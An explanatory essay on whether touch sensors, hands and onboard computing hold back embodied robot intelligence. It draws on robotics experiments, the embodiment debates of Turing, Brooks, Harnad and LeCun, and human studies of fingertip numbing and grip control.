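# Whether sensing, movement and real-time computing hardware hold back embodied machine intelligence

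## What an embodied machine must sense, move and compute

Embodied machine intelligence is the ability of a machine with a body, usually a robot, to sense its surroundings and act on them physically. Most industrial robots have little of it because they repeat motions that an engineer programmed for one place and one part. Researchers now aim at embodied general intelligence, the ability to carry out the wide range of physical tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. No robot yet has that range, and roboticists disagree about what is missing.

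Some researchers put touch first, because the human hand is dense with touch receptors and does much of its work out of sight. Others argue that robots need better hands and motors before they can do what people do. A third group points to the robot's onboard computer, which has to turn sensor readings into movement before the situation changes. Others disagree with all three and argue that present hardware would be enough if robots learned to use it better.

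### From camera image to motor

A person can plug in a charger in a second or two, barely looking. For a robot, the same task requires sensing, movement and real-time computing. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) at the Toyota Research Institute trained a robot arm to insert a plug into a socket. The arm ends in a gripper, a simple hand with two fingers that open and close. Cameras deliver about 30 images a second. One covers the whole scene, one shows the view from the robot's own position, and one sits on the wrist, close to the plug.

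The fingers hide the surfaces that grip the plug, so the robot can use tactile sensing there, which measures contact at its surface. Each finger has a pad with a 32-by-16 grid of pressure-sensitive points, and the pads produce a new pressure map about 99 times a second. Other tactile sensors also register sideways force, vibration or slip. Force sensing is coarser. It measures the total push or twist on a joint, wrist or finger, but not where contact occurs. The two can overlap. The two-handed robot used for delicate household tasks in *RT²C* (Ji, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has a tactile sensor in every fingertip, but the control software receives only six numbers from each, which describe the overall force and twist on that fingertip.

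A robot also needs proprioception, a sense of its own joint positions, movement and effort. Encoders supply much of it by measuring how far each joint has turned, and the current a motor draws roughly indicates how hard it is working. In *TacZero* (2026), which concerns the closely related task of putting a peg into a hole, the model receives these measurements together with images, which show where the objects lie relative to the hand, and touch signals, which reveal contact that an image may not show.

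All these readings go into a policy, the learned rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does. Yang and colleagues trained theirs by imitation. They recorded 231 demonstrations of plug insertion and kept the 202 that succeeded. Demonstrations often come from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot in real time. The operators who recorded demonstrations for Ji and colleagues wore gloves that vibrate to convey touch.

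The Toyota policy is small and handles one task. Many laboratories now start from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence describe the usual design in *RL Token* (2026). One part, already trained on images and text, encodes the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint state. A second part, the "action expert", starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into a movement. Developers train such models on up to tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then adapt them to a particular job with a few more hours.

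The output is a list of numbers. For the Toyota arm, each command consists of seven joint positions. The list gets longer with more degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways a hand or arm can move. The robot of Ji and colleagues has seven in each arm, 22 in each hand and five in the waist, 63 in all. At each joint, an actuator (a motor or other device with its gearing) produces the movement. A single attempt by a robot at a task, such as putting the plug in the socket, is called a rollout, and the experimenters count it as a success or a failure.

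### Slow plans and fast corrections

Large models take too long to compute each small movement separately, so they predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, in one pass. The model Xu and colleagues use produces 50 actions, enough for one second, and the robot typically carries out the first 20 or so before the model plans again from new images. For those 0.4 seconds the robot runs "open loop", meaning new camera images do not change the plan. If a plug catches on the rim of its socket, the planned motion continues. More frequent planning makes a robot more responsive, but it also takes more computing and creates more joins between chunks (*What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, 2026), and a bad join can jolt the arm.

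Faster controllers run underneath the policy. A joint controller repeatedly compares the joint's measured position with its target and adjusts the motor to close the gap, so that the arm does not sag while the large model is still computing. Software often has to add intermediate targets between those the policy sets. In *VTLA-RL* (2026), a study of grasping, the policy sets 20 targets a second and the software adds four points between each pair, which yields 100 commands a second. Between policy updates, a low-level controller uses the measured contact force to keep the gripper on target.

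Humanoid robots stack more of these loops. Figure, which makes humanoids, describes three layers in its announcement *Introducing Helix 02*. The slowest interprets the scene and the instruction and sets goals. The middle layer turns camera images, touch and proprioception into joint targets 200 times a second, and the bottom layer sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second to keep the robot balanced. Only the middle layer receives touch data; the bottom layer uses joint positions and the motion of the body. In Ji and colleagues' system, by contrast, a small network uses the latest fingertip and joint readings to correct every outgoing command, 30 times a second, while a large model plans. Each correction takes about 3 milliseconds, compared with 84 for a plan.

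A high command rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast a robot can react. The robot of Xu and colleagues receives 50 commands a second, but if it executes 20 of them per plan, its large model takes in new images only two or three times a second. How fast the robot can react to the plug on the rim depends on latency, the delay between a sensor reading and the movement based on it. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, calculates the model's share of that delay by adding the computing time of each part of the model to the time data spends travelling between devices. Running the model on the robot avoids network delay, but the robot's chips are weaker than those in a nearby server or a distant data centre. Jiang and colleagues regard ten plans a second as acceptable and 100 as high performance. They chose those figures by comparison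 with ordinary cameras, which take 24 to 60 images a second, so the figures don't measure how quickly a robot must respond to a slipping plug.

### Moravec's paradox

People have long been puzzled that an act they barely notice takes so much machinery. Moravec's paradox, which the roboticist Hans Moravec described in *Mind Children* (1988), is that it is fairly easy to get adult-level performance from computers on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

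Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have competed for hundreds of millions of years to find food and escape danger, and natural selection has refined their brains for it. Seeing and moving seem easy because the brain is so good at them. Written arithmetic is recent, and people are bad at it. In *Robots, After All* (2003), Moravec called humans "veteran overachievers at perception and navigation" who need billions of neurons to process about one digit a second.

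In its original sense, the paradox is about computation. It doesn't directly support the idea that robots lack good skin or good hands. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec wrote that factories already had mechanical arms fit for manual work, and that the artificial brain was missing. He estimated the computing power such a brain would need by starting from the retina, which detects edges and motion about ten million times a second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes at least a billion instructions a second. Because the brain weighs some 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, Moravec estimated that the whole brain would require roughly 100 trillion instructions a second. He later called this a risky extrapolation.

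Jiang and colleagues use a specification that gives NVIDIA's B100, a data-centre chip, a peak speed of 1,750 trillion arithmetic operations a second. The comparison with Moravec's estimate is inexact, because he counted instructions, which are not quite the same as arithmetic operations, and a data-centre chip is not a robot's onboard computer. Still, if his estimate was even roughly right, machines have lacked something besides raw processing power.

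### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

People who say that robots need touch, better hands or faster computers can mean different things by "need", and evidence against the claim in one sense may not count against it in another.

They may mean that the capability is necessary in principle, meaning that no machine could do the task without it. One working counterexample refutes such a claim. Xu and colleagues' robot plugs in a charger using three cameras and proprioception but no touch sensor, even though the prongs and the socket are not always in clear view. Touch is therefore not necessary in principle for plugging in a charger, though it might be for finding a key at the bottom of a full bag.

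People who call a capability necessary often mean only that a robot needs it to reach a given speed or reliability. A robot that succeeds nine times in ten without the capability shows that the task can be done without it, but may still be useless to a customer. Moravec reported that buyers routinely rejected mobile robots that worked flawlessly for a month and then wedged themselves in a corner or fell down the stairs. Buyers wanted something closer to six months without trouble. Laboratory tests are rarely extensive enough to show that level of reliability. Even 60 rollouts without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 5%.

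For forecasts, the most important question is whether the lack of a capability is delaying progress now, which is different from whether the capability is necessary in principle. Every robot needs motors, but that does not show that today's motors are delaying progress. A lack of touch could be delaying progress even if cameras would eventually suffice, for example if robots with touch learned the same skill from far fewer demonstrations.

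### Testing for a binding constraint

Economists have a similar problem when they try to explain why a country stays poor. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) notes that developing countries greatly expanded schooling but on average did not grow richer as a result. Those economies may have been short of something other than skills. The paper treats a factor as a binding constraint only when it is scarce relative to the other factors it must work with, and one test is whether more of it would change the result.

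The same test carries over to robots. A binding constraint is a limit whose easing, with everything else held fixed, would improve the outcome. Nothing in this definition restricts the number of binding constraints to one. Suppose a robot learns to insert plugs, and suppose its successes in 100 attempts come out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | 200 demonstrations | 2,000 demonstrations |
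|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 40 | 60 |
| Cameras and touch | 55 | 90 |

With cameras and 200 demonstrations, the robot succeeds 40 times. Adding touch alone raises this by 15, and adding more demonstrations alone raises it by 20, so both sensing and data limit performance. Adding both raises it by 50, more than the two separate gains combined, because the robot also learns to use its touch sensor from the extra demonstrations. Touch therefore adds 15 successes when demonstrations are few and 30 when they are plentiful. If a faster computer left the original figure at 40, computing would not limit performance at that point. It could do so later, once the robot reached 90 successes and most of the remaining failures came from slow reactions.

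Real experiments can come close to this design. Yang and colleagues varied only the sensors, keeping the demonstrations, type of model and training settings the same. With neither a wrist camera nor touch pads, their robot inserted the plug in 9 of 60 rollouts. Adding the wrist camera raised that to 20, adding touch pads instead raised it to 28, and adding both raised it to 30. Close-range sensing was clearly a binding constraint at first, but once the robot had touch pads, the wrist camera added very little, and half of the attempts still failed for some other reason. Xu and colleagues kept the hardware the same and let their robot practice by trial and error for a few hours at most. It was already fairly reliable at inserting a charger, and practice made it about three times faster at the hardest part, so learning was a binding constraint on its speed.

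What a machine must sense also depends on the task. When Ji and colleagues retrained their fast network without fingertip and arm-torque readings, success at dealing cards from a stack fell from 75% to zero. Success at tightening a light bulb fell only from 90% to 80%, or two fewer successes in 20 attempts. Because they removed touch and torque together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from touch alone.

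Delay is harder to measure than success because nobody can rerun the past decade of robotics with better fingertip sensors. Santos and Hani list other signs that a factor is the binding constraint: its price is high, producers put effort into working around the shortage, and those who need little of it do best. If touch is the scarce factor in robotics, laboratories should be paying high prices for good sensors, finding ways to do without them, and getting their best results on tasks with little contact. The cameras in the palms of Figure's robot look like such a workaround, since they show objects that the head camera cannot. But the robot also has fingertip sensors that register a force of three grams, so the company has evidently not treated the cameras as a full replacement for touch.

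## The view that intelligence needs a sensing, acting body

Some researchers hold that a machine cannot become intelligent unless it can sense the world and act on it. If they are right, poor touch sensors, clumsy hands or slow onboard computers could hold back every kind of machine intelligence, including the kind that writes essays and proves theorems.

### Turing's two routes

Alan Turing considered the idea in *Intelligent Machinery*, a paper he wrote in 1948 that was first published in 1970. He wrote that one way to build a thinking machine would be to "take a man as a whole" and replace every part with machinery. The parts would include television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers and wheels, and an immense computer would control the body from a distance. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, and Turing thought this would seriously endanger ordinary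 citizens.

Turing thought that giving a machine a sensing, acting body was probably the "sure" way to make it think, but he set the idea aside as too slow and impractical, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*. Turing proposed instead to see what a "brain" could do more or less without a body, and listed five fields to try: games such as chess, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

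Turing's word "sure" doesn't imply that a thinking machine needs a body. A machine that copied a whole person, including the body, should think because people do, but there may be other ways to build a machine that thinks.

### Brooks and behaviour-based robots

Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, made the stronger claim that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world, which means connecting it to the world through sensors and actuators rather than typed input and output. He called this the physical grounding hypothesis. Most AI programs of the time manipulated symbols. A perception system was supposed to describe a scene as a list of named objects and relations, such as boxes, bananas and what was above what, and a reasoning program would then work out a plan. Brooks argued that a robot does not need such an elaborate internal description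 because "the world is its own best model", always complete and up to date, as long as the robot senses it in the right way and often enough.

His group at MIT built robots with layers of control, each linking sensing directly to action. In a robot called Allen, the lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, stronger for nearer objects, and added the forces to get a direction. A second layer chose a new random heading every ten seconds or so. The third looked for distant places and steered towards them. Higher layers could override the output of lower ones, but the obstacle avoidance kept running.

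Brooks's robots needed little sensing or computing hardware. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, ran three layers of control on a single chip with 256 logic gates, and each of their four sensors reported only whether something was closer than a set distance. They still chased moving objects and stopped before hitting them. Brooks was arguing that intelligence needs a body, but his robots are poor evidence that the body must be well equipped, at least for getting around a room.

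Brooks, like Moravec, appealed to evolution to argue that bodies come first. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates about 550 million years ago, humans 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move about and sense enough to survive. He recognized that an opponent could use the same dates to argue that progress became fast once symbols arrived, so perhaps symbols are the key invention and researchers can start there. Brooks answered that mobile robots built on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. That was a fair point about mobile robots, but it is weak evidence about machines that don't need to move around.

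A year later Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, named situatedness and embodiment as two cornerstones of the approach. Situatedness means dealing directly with one's surroundings instead of with a description of them. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and proposes operating systems and databases as real environments in which a software agent can act. An agent that edits files, runs programs and reads the error messages is situated in Brooks's sense, although it has no body.

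### The symbol grounding problem

The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, gave a different reason for thinking that a machine needs senses. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary would be led from symbols to more symbols, without ever finding out what any of them refers to. Harnad added in a footnote that access to the entire body of Chinese literature would leave the task just as impossible. He thought that a program that manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in the same position, so its output means something only to the people who read it.

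His proposed solution builds up from the senses in three steps:

1. The system forms copies of what reaches its sensors, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina. These allow it to tell two horses apart.
2. It learns which features reliably separate horses from everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to them. Harnad suggested neural networks for this step.
3. It combines grounded names into descriptions. A system that has learned "horse" and "stripes" from experience can take in "a zebra is a horse with stripes" and recognise the first zebra it meets.

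Only the elementary words must be grounded in direct experience, and the rest of the language is grounded through them. The scheme also requires less of a body than people sometimes assume. Harnad explicitly left motor skills out of the discussion, though he expected them to matter as much as the senses. A camera attached to a neural network could in principle do everything in the zebra example.

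Harnad also wrote that grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem only for people who want to model the mind. If ungrounded symbols alone produced all the performance that AI researchers wanted, they would have no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine. But he suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

The textbook *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches that text is ungrounded. Its example is that people can make a thumbs-up with their eyes closed because they know what the gesture feels like. But the philosophy paper *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) treats a link to sensory and motor representations as only one type of grounding, and argues that Harnad's proposal fails to solve even his own problem.

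### Animals, infants and the embodied Turing test

In Turing's better-known test, from 1950, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in a typed conversation. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, proposed an embodied Turing test, which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Researchers would start with worms and work up through flies, fish and rodents to primates, comparing the artificial animals with recordings of real ones.

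The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues expect that most of the work of building general AI will be in matching what animals can do, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence will be considerably smaller. They argue that the circuits that control movement can already adapt and generalise from a few observations. Zador also says in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that even the simplest animals live for years without supervision, finding their way and their food.

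The test is open to simulated animals as well as physical robots. A simulated rat has whatever skin and muscles the programmer gives it, so the limits of real sensors and motors can't hold it back. Yet Zador and colleagues judged in 2022 that machines were far from animal-level control of their bodies "even in simulation", so better hardware would not have been enough, at least at that time.

Others look for evidence in human development. Perla Maiolino (2025), a roboticist at Oxford, explains in *The science of human touch* that touch is the first sense to appear. Sensitivity begins at around eight weeks of gestation and spreads across the body in the second trimester, long before sight or hearing works reliably. Researchers think that this early exploration through touch helps infants begin to understand weight, resistance and support. Maiolino concludes that machines that rarely touch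 anything cannot be expected to reach human-level competence in the physical world.

The order of development is weak evidence for that conclusion. A foetus has plenty to touch and little to see, so touch might develop first even if later abilities don't depend on it. A better test would compare children who had normal touch early in life with children who did not. Maiolino's conclusion also concerns physical competence, which is narrower than intelligence.

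### How much a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to found the company AMI, bases his argument on the amount of data that reaches a child's senses. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes him as saying that the optic nerve carries roughly 20 megabytes a second. Sascha Brodsky's report *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* puts a child's waking time by the age of four at about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Multiplying the two gives a little over 10<sup>15</sup> bytes. LeCun compared this with 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read.

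He has also used quite different figures. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as putting the optic nerve at about one megabyte a second and the training text of a large model at 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, or 400,000 years of reading. With the same 16,000 hours, the two versions compare as follows:

| Optic nerve, per second | Child's visual data | Model's text | Child relative to model |
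|---|---|---|---|
| 20 megabytes | 1,152 trillion bytes | 20 trillion bytes | 58 times as much |
| 1 megabyte | 58 trillion bytes | 100 trillion bytes | 0.6 times as much |

The child has a huge lead in the first row but not in the second. LeCun has more recently claimed that the amounts are about equal, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. If so, volume can't explain why the child understands the physical world better. The argument then depends on what images contain that text leaves out, such as how things fall, roll and spill.

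Bytes are a crude measure of that. An hour of looking at the same bedroom wall sends as many bytes through the optic nerve as an hour of watching someone cook. LeCun accepts that video is redundant, but thinks it contains a lot of information about how the world works. A comment on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that current models train on images as well as text, and that a fair comparison with humans should include blind and deafblind people. LeCun says that for blind children, touch takes the place of sight. If touch delivers far less data and blind children still grow up as intelligent as others, the number of bytes cannot be what matters.

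LeCun has a better case with language. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child hears at most about 105 million words in four years, using a deliberately high estimate of 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. At six bytes a word, that is less than a hundred-thousandth of the text in the table's second row. Something other than words must be helping the child, but it could be inheritance as well as the senses. Zador and colleagues, who include LeCun, stress that animals get much of their ability from evolution. Four years of visual input may therefore add less than the byte count suggests.

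Even if LeCun is right, the remedy may not involve a body. AMI trains its models on video, which requires no skin or hands, and LeCun reports that the models can already detect when something impossible happens on screen.

### What machines without bodies have done

Most of these arguments predate the success of language models, which learned to write fluently from text. Brooks himself conceded in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that the models surpassed what anyone had expected soon, without the experience of the real world that researchers had thought necessary. He says he was among those astonished.

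An even harder case has since come from mathematics. In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The agents did not need physical contact with a fluid to find the proof. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to early December, during a wave of AI results. Turing had listed both languages and mathematics as suitable fields for a brain without a body.

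Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, admits to surprise at what ChatGPT can do but still denies that it understands any of it. In his view, its words get their meaning from the experience of the people who wrote its training text, who had seen things like cats and mats. He suggests that language at such a scale has regularities that help the model do without experience of its own. For Harnad, the relevant test is whether a machine can match people both in conversation and in what it can do with a robot body.

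Harnad may be right that the models borrow their meaning, since people with bodies developed mathematics and language, and no model has had to invent them from nothing. Turing thought that people learn largely from the culture around them, a process he called "cultural search", and text gives a machine much of that culture. But in that case the bodies that mattered belonged to the people who wrote the text, and the machine didn't need one of its own. The claim that every intelligent machine needs its own senses and limbs holds only if "intelligence" means something that proving a famous theorem doesn't demonstrate.

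The roboticist Sergey Levine was more careful in an older interview with NVIDIA, saying that all the intelligent creatures we know of have bodies, but "perhaps they don't have to be" embodied. He illustrated Moravec's paradox with chess, which a machine can play far more easily than it can pick up the pieces.

LeCun's usual reply to people impressed by text-trained models is that there are still no domestic robots and no machine can do what a house cat does. A proof consists entirely of symbols, a computer can check every line, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. A robot reaching for a full glass, by contrast, has to deal with the glass's weight, a wet surface and fingers that block the camera's view, and it spills water if it fails. Brooks adds that engineers have long had ways to record and transmit language, but nothing comparable for touch.

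Success with text has some relevance to robots. Training on images and text helps a vision-language-action model connect an instruction such as "pick up the red mug" to the right object, but it doesn't provide information about how hard to squeeze.

A hardware limit could therefore delay embodied intelligence without delaying machine intelligence in general. Better fingertips might greatly improve a robot that deals cards, but they would not have helped OpenAI's agents finish their proof any sooner. Hardware could still slow thinking that depends on physical work. A machine can design chemistry experiments without hands, but if it also has to run them, a clumsy gripper could slow the chemistry down.

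## The view that robots first need a rich sense of touch

The best-known case for putting touch first comes from the same 2025 essay in which Brooks conceded how well language models had done without bodies. Brooks argues that today's humanoid robots will not learn to be dexterous, however much companies spend on training them, because the companies are collecting the wrong data. The argument has four steps:

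1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers had already worked out how to present each kind of signal to a learning system.
2. Nobody has done this for touch, and there is no established way to capture, store and replay it.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch.
4. Videos of people's hands contain no touch, so a robot that learns from them alone will not become dexterous.

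Brooks had Figure and Tesla in mind. Figure had just announced that it would teach its humanoids new skills from first-person video of people doing everyday tasks. According to a press report that Brooks quotes, Tesla was moving away from motion-capture suits and teleoperation for its Optimus robot. Tesla's workers instead wore five cameras on a helmet and backpack while they folded T-shirts and picked things up.

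### How speech, images and text reach a learning system

Engineers often describe the successes in speech, images and text as "end-to-end" learning, because the system learns everything between the input and the answer. Brooks objects that people still chose the input.

Speech systems usually process a microphone's signal before passing it to a network, although the network could take the raw signal as tens of thousands of loudness readings a second. They boost the high frequencies, which help to distinguish consonants. Then they cut the sound into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands. Much of this processing comes from telephone engineering. To fit more calls on a wire, engineers had to find out which parts of the signal a listener needs.

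For images, software first arranges the camera's numbers in a grid, so that neighbouring points stay neighbours. A convolutional network then applies the same small detectors across the whole grid, so it can recognise a cat in the lower left of a picture as well as one at the top. Kunihiko Fukushima, who developed an early version in the 1970s, took the idea from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. For text, a program splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments such as "ing". It then converts each token into a list of numbers, which has 12,288 entries in GPT-3.

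Brooks is right that all three systems have a front end, but people designed much less of some front ends than of others. The convolutional design builds in the assumption that position doesn't matter, but the network learns its own detectors for edges and textures. Brooks notes that image labelling improved when researchers dropped their hand-written methods for finding boundaries, shapes and shading. He also says that a program chooses the tokens from statistics, and that training sets the numbers that represent them. Many newer image networks have dropped convolution. They cut a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate, though they tend to need more training images.

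So a network can learn from a signal that engineers don't thoroughly understand. The premise is still partly right, since a well-chosen front end lets a network learn from less data. This matters for robots because recordings of touch are scarce.

Touch sensing may also be able to use the early processing stages developed for vision. The pads on the Toyota robot's gripper produce a grid of pressures, much like a small image, and an edge leaves the same pattern whether it presses on the left or the right of the pad. The pads roughly tripled the robot's success at inserting a plug, even though they were developed without anything like the century of engineering that went into telephones.

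### Recording touch

Telephone engineers knew that a compressed signal still contained everything that mattered if the listener understood the call. There is no such test for touch, because nobody can play back the feel of picking up a match and ask a second person whether anything is missing. This is a more serious problem than storage, since a computer can store touch readings as easily as any other numbers, but engineers don't know in advance which readings are worth taking.

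A slower substitute is to compare robot policies trained with and without a touch signal, as the Toyota team did. Each comparison covers only one task, but it doesn't require anyone to feel the recording.

It is harder to record what skilled people feel through touch. A teleoperator who can't feel what the robot is holding works as if with numb hands, and a policy trained on those demonstrations learns to work the same way. Brooks describes an attempt by Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT to improve on this. A person wears a glove with a robot hand rigidly attached about 10 centimetres from their own hand and parallel to it. The robot's fingers follow the wearer's, and sensors in its fingers and palm record the contact. The wearer feels only forces at the joints. Brooks first wrote that the device also stimulated the fingertips, but corrected this after checking with Agrawal. He thinks the glove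 improves on video but still captures far less than a person feels.

### What the hand senses

Brooks reports that the hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 mechanoreceptors, nerve endings that respond to pressure, stretch or vibration, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. The number is common in the literature. For example, *Properties of cutaneous mechanoreceptors in the human hand related to touch sensation* (1984) refers to 17,000 "tactile units".

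The figure is an estimate that goes back to Johansson and Vallbo (1979), who worked out the relative density of tactile units in different parts of the hand. They then used counts of the fibres in one of the hand's main nerves to estimate absolute densities, arriving at 241 units per square centimetre at the fingertip and 58 in the palm.

Each unit is one nerve fibre together with all the endings it serves. *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body* (Corniani and Saal, 2020) explains that a fibre of the most common type branches to about 40 endings, and that one hand has more than 155,000 endings of that type alone. The 17,000 units are therefore the separate fibres that run from the hand to the spinal cord. About a million fibres leave each eye, so the hand's number of fibres is not unusually large. Its touch is rich mainly because the fibres respond to different things. The table's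 shares for each type come from Corniani and Saal, and most of its frequencies come from *Surface strain measurements of fingertip skin under shearing*.

| Fibre type | Ending | Share of fibres | What it signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-adapting I | Meissner corpuscle | 43% | Skin in motion, especially at 5 to 50 vibrations a second: first contact, small slips, friction |
| Slowly adapting I | Merkel cells | 25% | Steady pressure and slow changes, including edges and shape |
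| Slowly adapting II | Probably Ruffini endings | 19% | Stretching of the skin, as when a held object pulls sideways |
| Fast-adapting II | Pacinian corpuscle | Up to 13% | Fast vibration, best at 200 to 300 a second, as when a held tool hits something |

A robot's touch pad senses only part of what a human fingertip does. Each Toyota pad has 512 pressure points, about half of Brooks's figure for a fingertip, but the pads fall further short in what they can detect. A sensor needs at least two readings per vibration to register it, so a pad producing 99 pressure maps a second can follow vibrations only up to about 50 a second. That covers most of the Meissner range but misses the vibrations to which Pacinian corpuscles are most sensitive. The pads also don't measure sideways stretch.

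A flat grid is a poor model of a fingertip because the whole fingertip changes shape when it presses on something, and nerve fibres at its sides and end respond along with those under the point of contact.

Still, a list of what the hand can sense doesn't show what a task needs. Brooks mentions about fifteen families of neurons involved in touch, and quotes a description of touch that includes sensing temperature and the chemical in chilli peppers. Sensing either of these helps little in lighting a match. Experiments that take touch away give better evidence of what a task needs.

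### Experiments with numbed fingers

Brooks's main evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes seven seconds to remove a match from a box and light it. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and the task takes about four times as long. She tries many times to get a match out of the box and fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table. She then goes back to the box, gets hold of a match and fumbles to turn it the right way round before lighting it.

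The videos show one person doing one task, so they can't show how much attempts normally vary or how other people would cope. The size of the slowdown could be unusual. Lack of practice probably doesn't explain the slowdown, since she had already done the task once. She still succeeded in the second video, which is evidence that lighting a match doesn't strictly require feeling in the fingertips. But she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the force in her muscles, so she wasn't relying on sight alone.

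Experiments on touch and grip have found that people normally hold an object with only 10 to 40% more force than they need to stop it slipping. They start adjusting to a slippery surface about 100 milliseconds after first contact, and if the object slips slightly, they tighten their grip within 60 to 80 milliseconds.

In *Independent control of human finger-tip forces at individual digits during precision lifting* (Edin, Westling and Johansson, 1992), people lifted an object with the finger and thumb on surfaces with different friction. People with normal feeling lifted more with the digit on the rougher side, so that both sides were about equally safe from slipping. After a nerve block, the forces no longer matched the surfaces. People gripped with large and variable safety margins, but the object still slipped in 14% of trials, more often than normal.

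*Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits* found a weaker effect. People with numbed fingers held a 665-gram object about as firmly as before and didn't visibly drop it, though the anaesthetic impaired their control of force and twist. The paper suggests that feeling elsewhere in the hand and forearm may have helped. It also notes that earlier studies used lighter objects, of 50 to 400 grams, held in a two-finger pinch with both digits numb.

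A robot without touch can partly compensate by squeezing harder. That works for a plug or a hammer, but the range of force that will hold a ripe tomato or a full paper cup without crushing it is much narrower.

Even a well-controlled anaesthesia experiment has a weakness as evidence about robots, because it removes a sense from someone who has always relied on it, whereas a robot could learn without touch from the start. A manipulation researcher who signed as Oliver made a similar point in a comment on Brooks's essay. The woman with the matches had never handled anything without touch, yet she found a new strategy in about 20 seconds. Oliver was sure that with many more attempts she would do about as well numb as with normal feeling.

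*Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes* (Ung, Magnotti and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on that prediction. The researchers asked 11 people to put small metal pegs into holes half a millimetre wider than the pegs, then take them out. A surgeon numbed the thumb, index and middle fingers of one of each participant's hands. Before the numbing, participants could distinguish two points 3 to 4 millimetres apart on a fingertip. Afterwards, they couldn't distinguish them even at 15 millimetres, the limit of the measuring device.

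Everyone completed the task with numb fingers, but they took longer and used more force. Six participants also had a salt-water injection on the same day, which did not have these effects. Vision partly made up for the lost touch. In the first group of five, people's eyes normally moved about 160 milliseconds ahead of the hand as they placed the pegs. With numb fingers, this lead shrank to about 70 milliseconds because they watched their fingers instead of looking ahead to the next hole.

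Each person made 320 peg movements with the numb hand, and Ung and colleagues found no consistent sign of improvement. That counts against Oliver's prediction, at least within a single session. The anaesthetic may also have dulled people's sense of where their fingers were, which the team did not test, so the loss of touch at the skin may not explain the whole effect.

People who have lived without touch for years are a better guide to what practice can achieve. Miall reports in *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture* that people with long-term sensory loss still have trouble controlling their hand posture. One of Brooks's readers offered a more encouraging case, a person born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that this person works as a law clerk, and that videos show dexterity very different from what factory work or nursing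 requires.

Overall, the human evidence supports the claim that touch makes people faster, gentler and less likely to let things slip, but it gives little support to the idea that most handling is impossible without touch. Brooks gives a better example of handling that requires touch when he describes reaching into the inner pocket of a bag, recognising several objects without seeing them, and pulling out the right one. A camera outside the bag can't help with this task, however long the robot trains.

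### What video of hands leaves out

Even if a robot needs touch while it works, it could still learn a lot from video, such as where to hold a shirt, which sleeve to fold first and what the finished pile should look like. It could then learn how hard to pull by practising with its own sensors. Brooks says only that visual data "alone" can't be enough, which is compatible with using video for the first stage of training.

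Another reader suggested that enough video might make up for the missing touch, since language models became fluent from text despite having no senses.

The comparison fails because a language model produces the same kind of data it was trained on, while a robot trained on video has to produce forces, which the video doesn't record. A hand holding an egg looks much the same whether it is gripping gently or almost hard enough to crack the shell. Video does contain some indirect evidence of force, such as a sponge compressing under a thumb, but less for hard objects, which barely change shape. The same reader acknowledged that there is no supply of data on dexterity comparable to the internet's supply of text.

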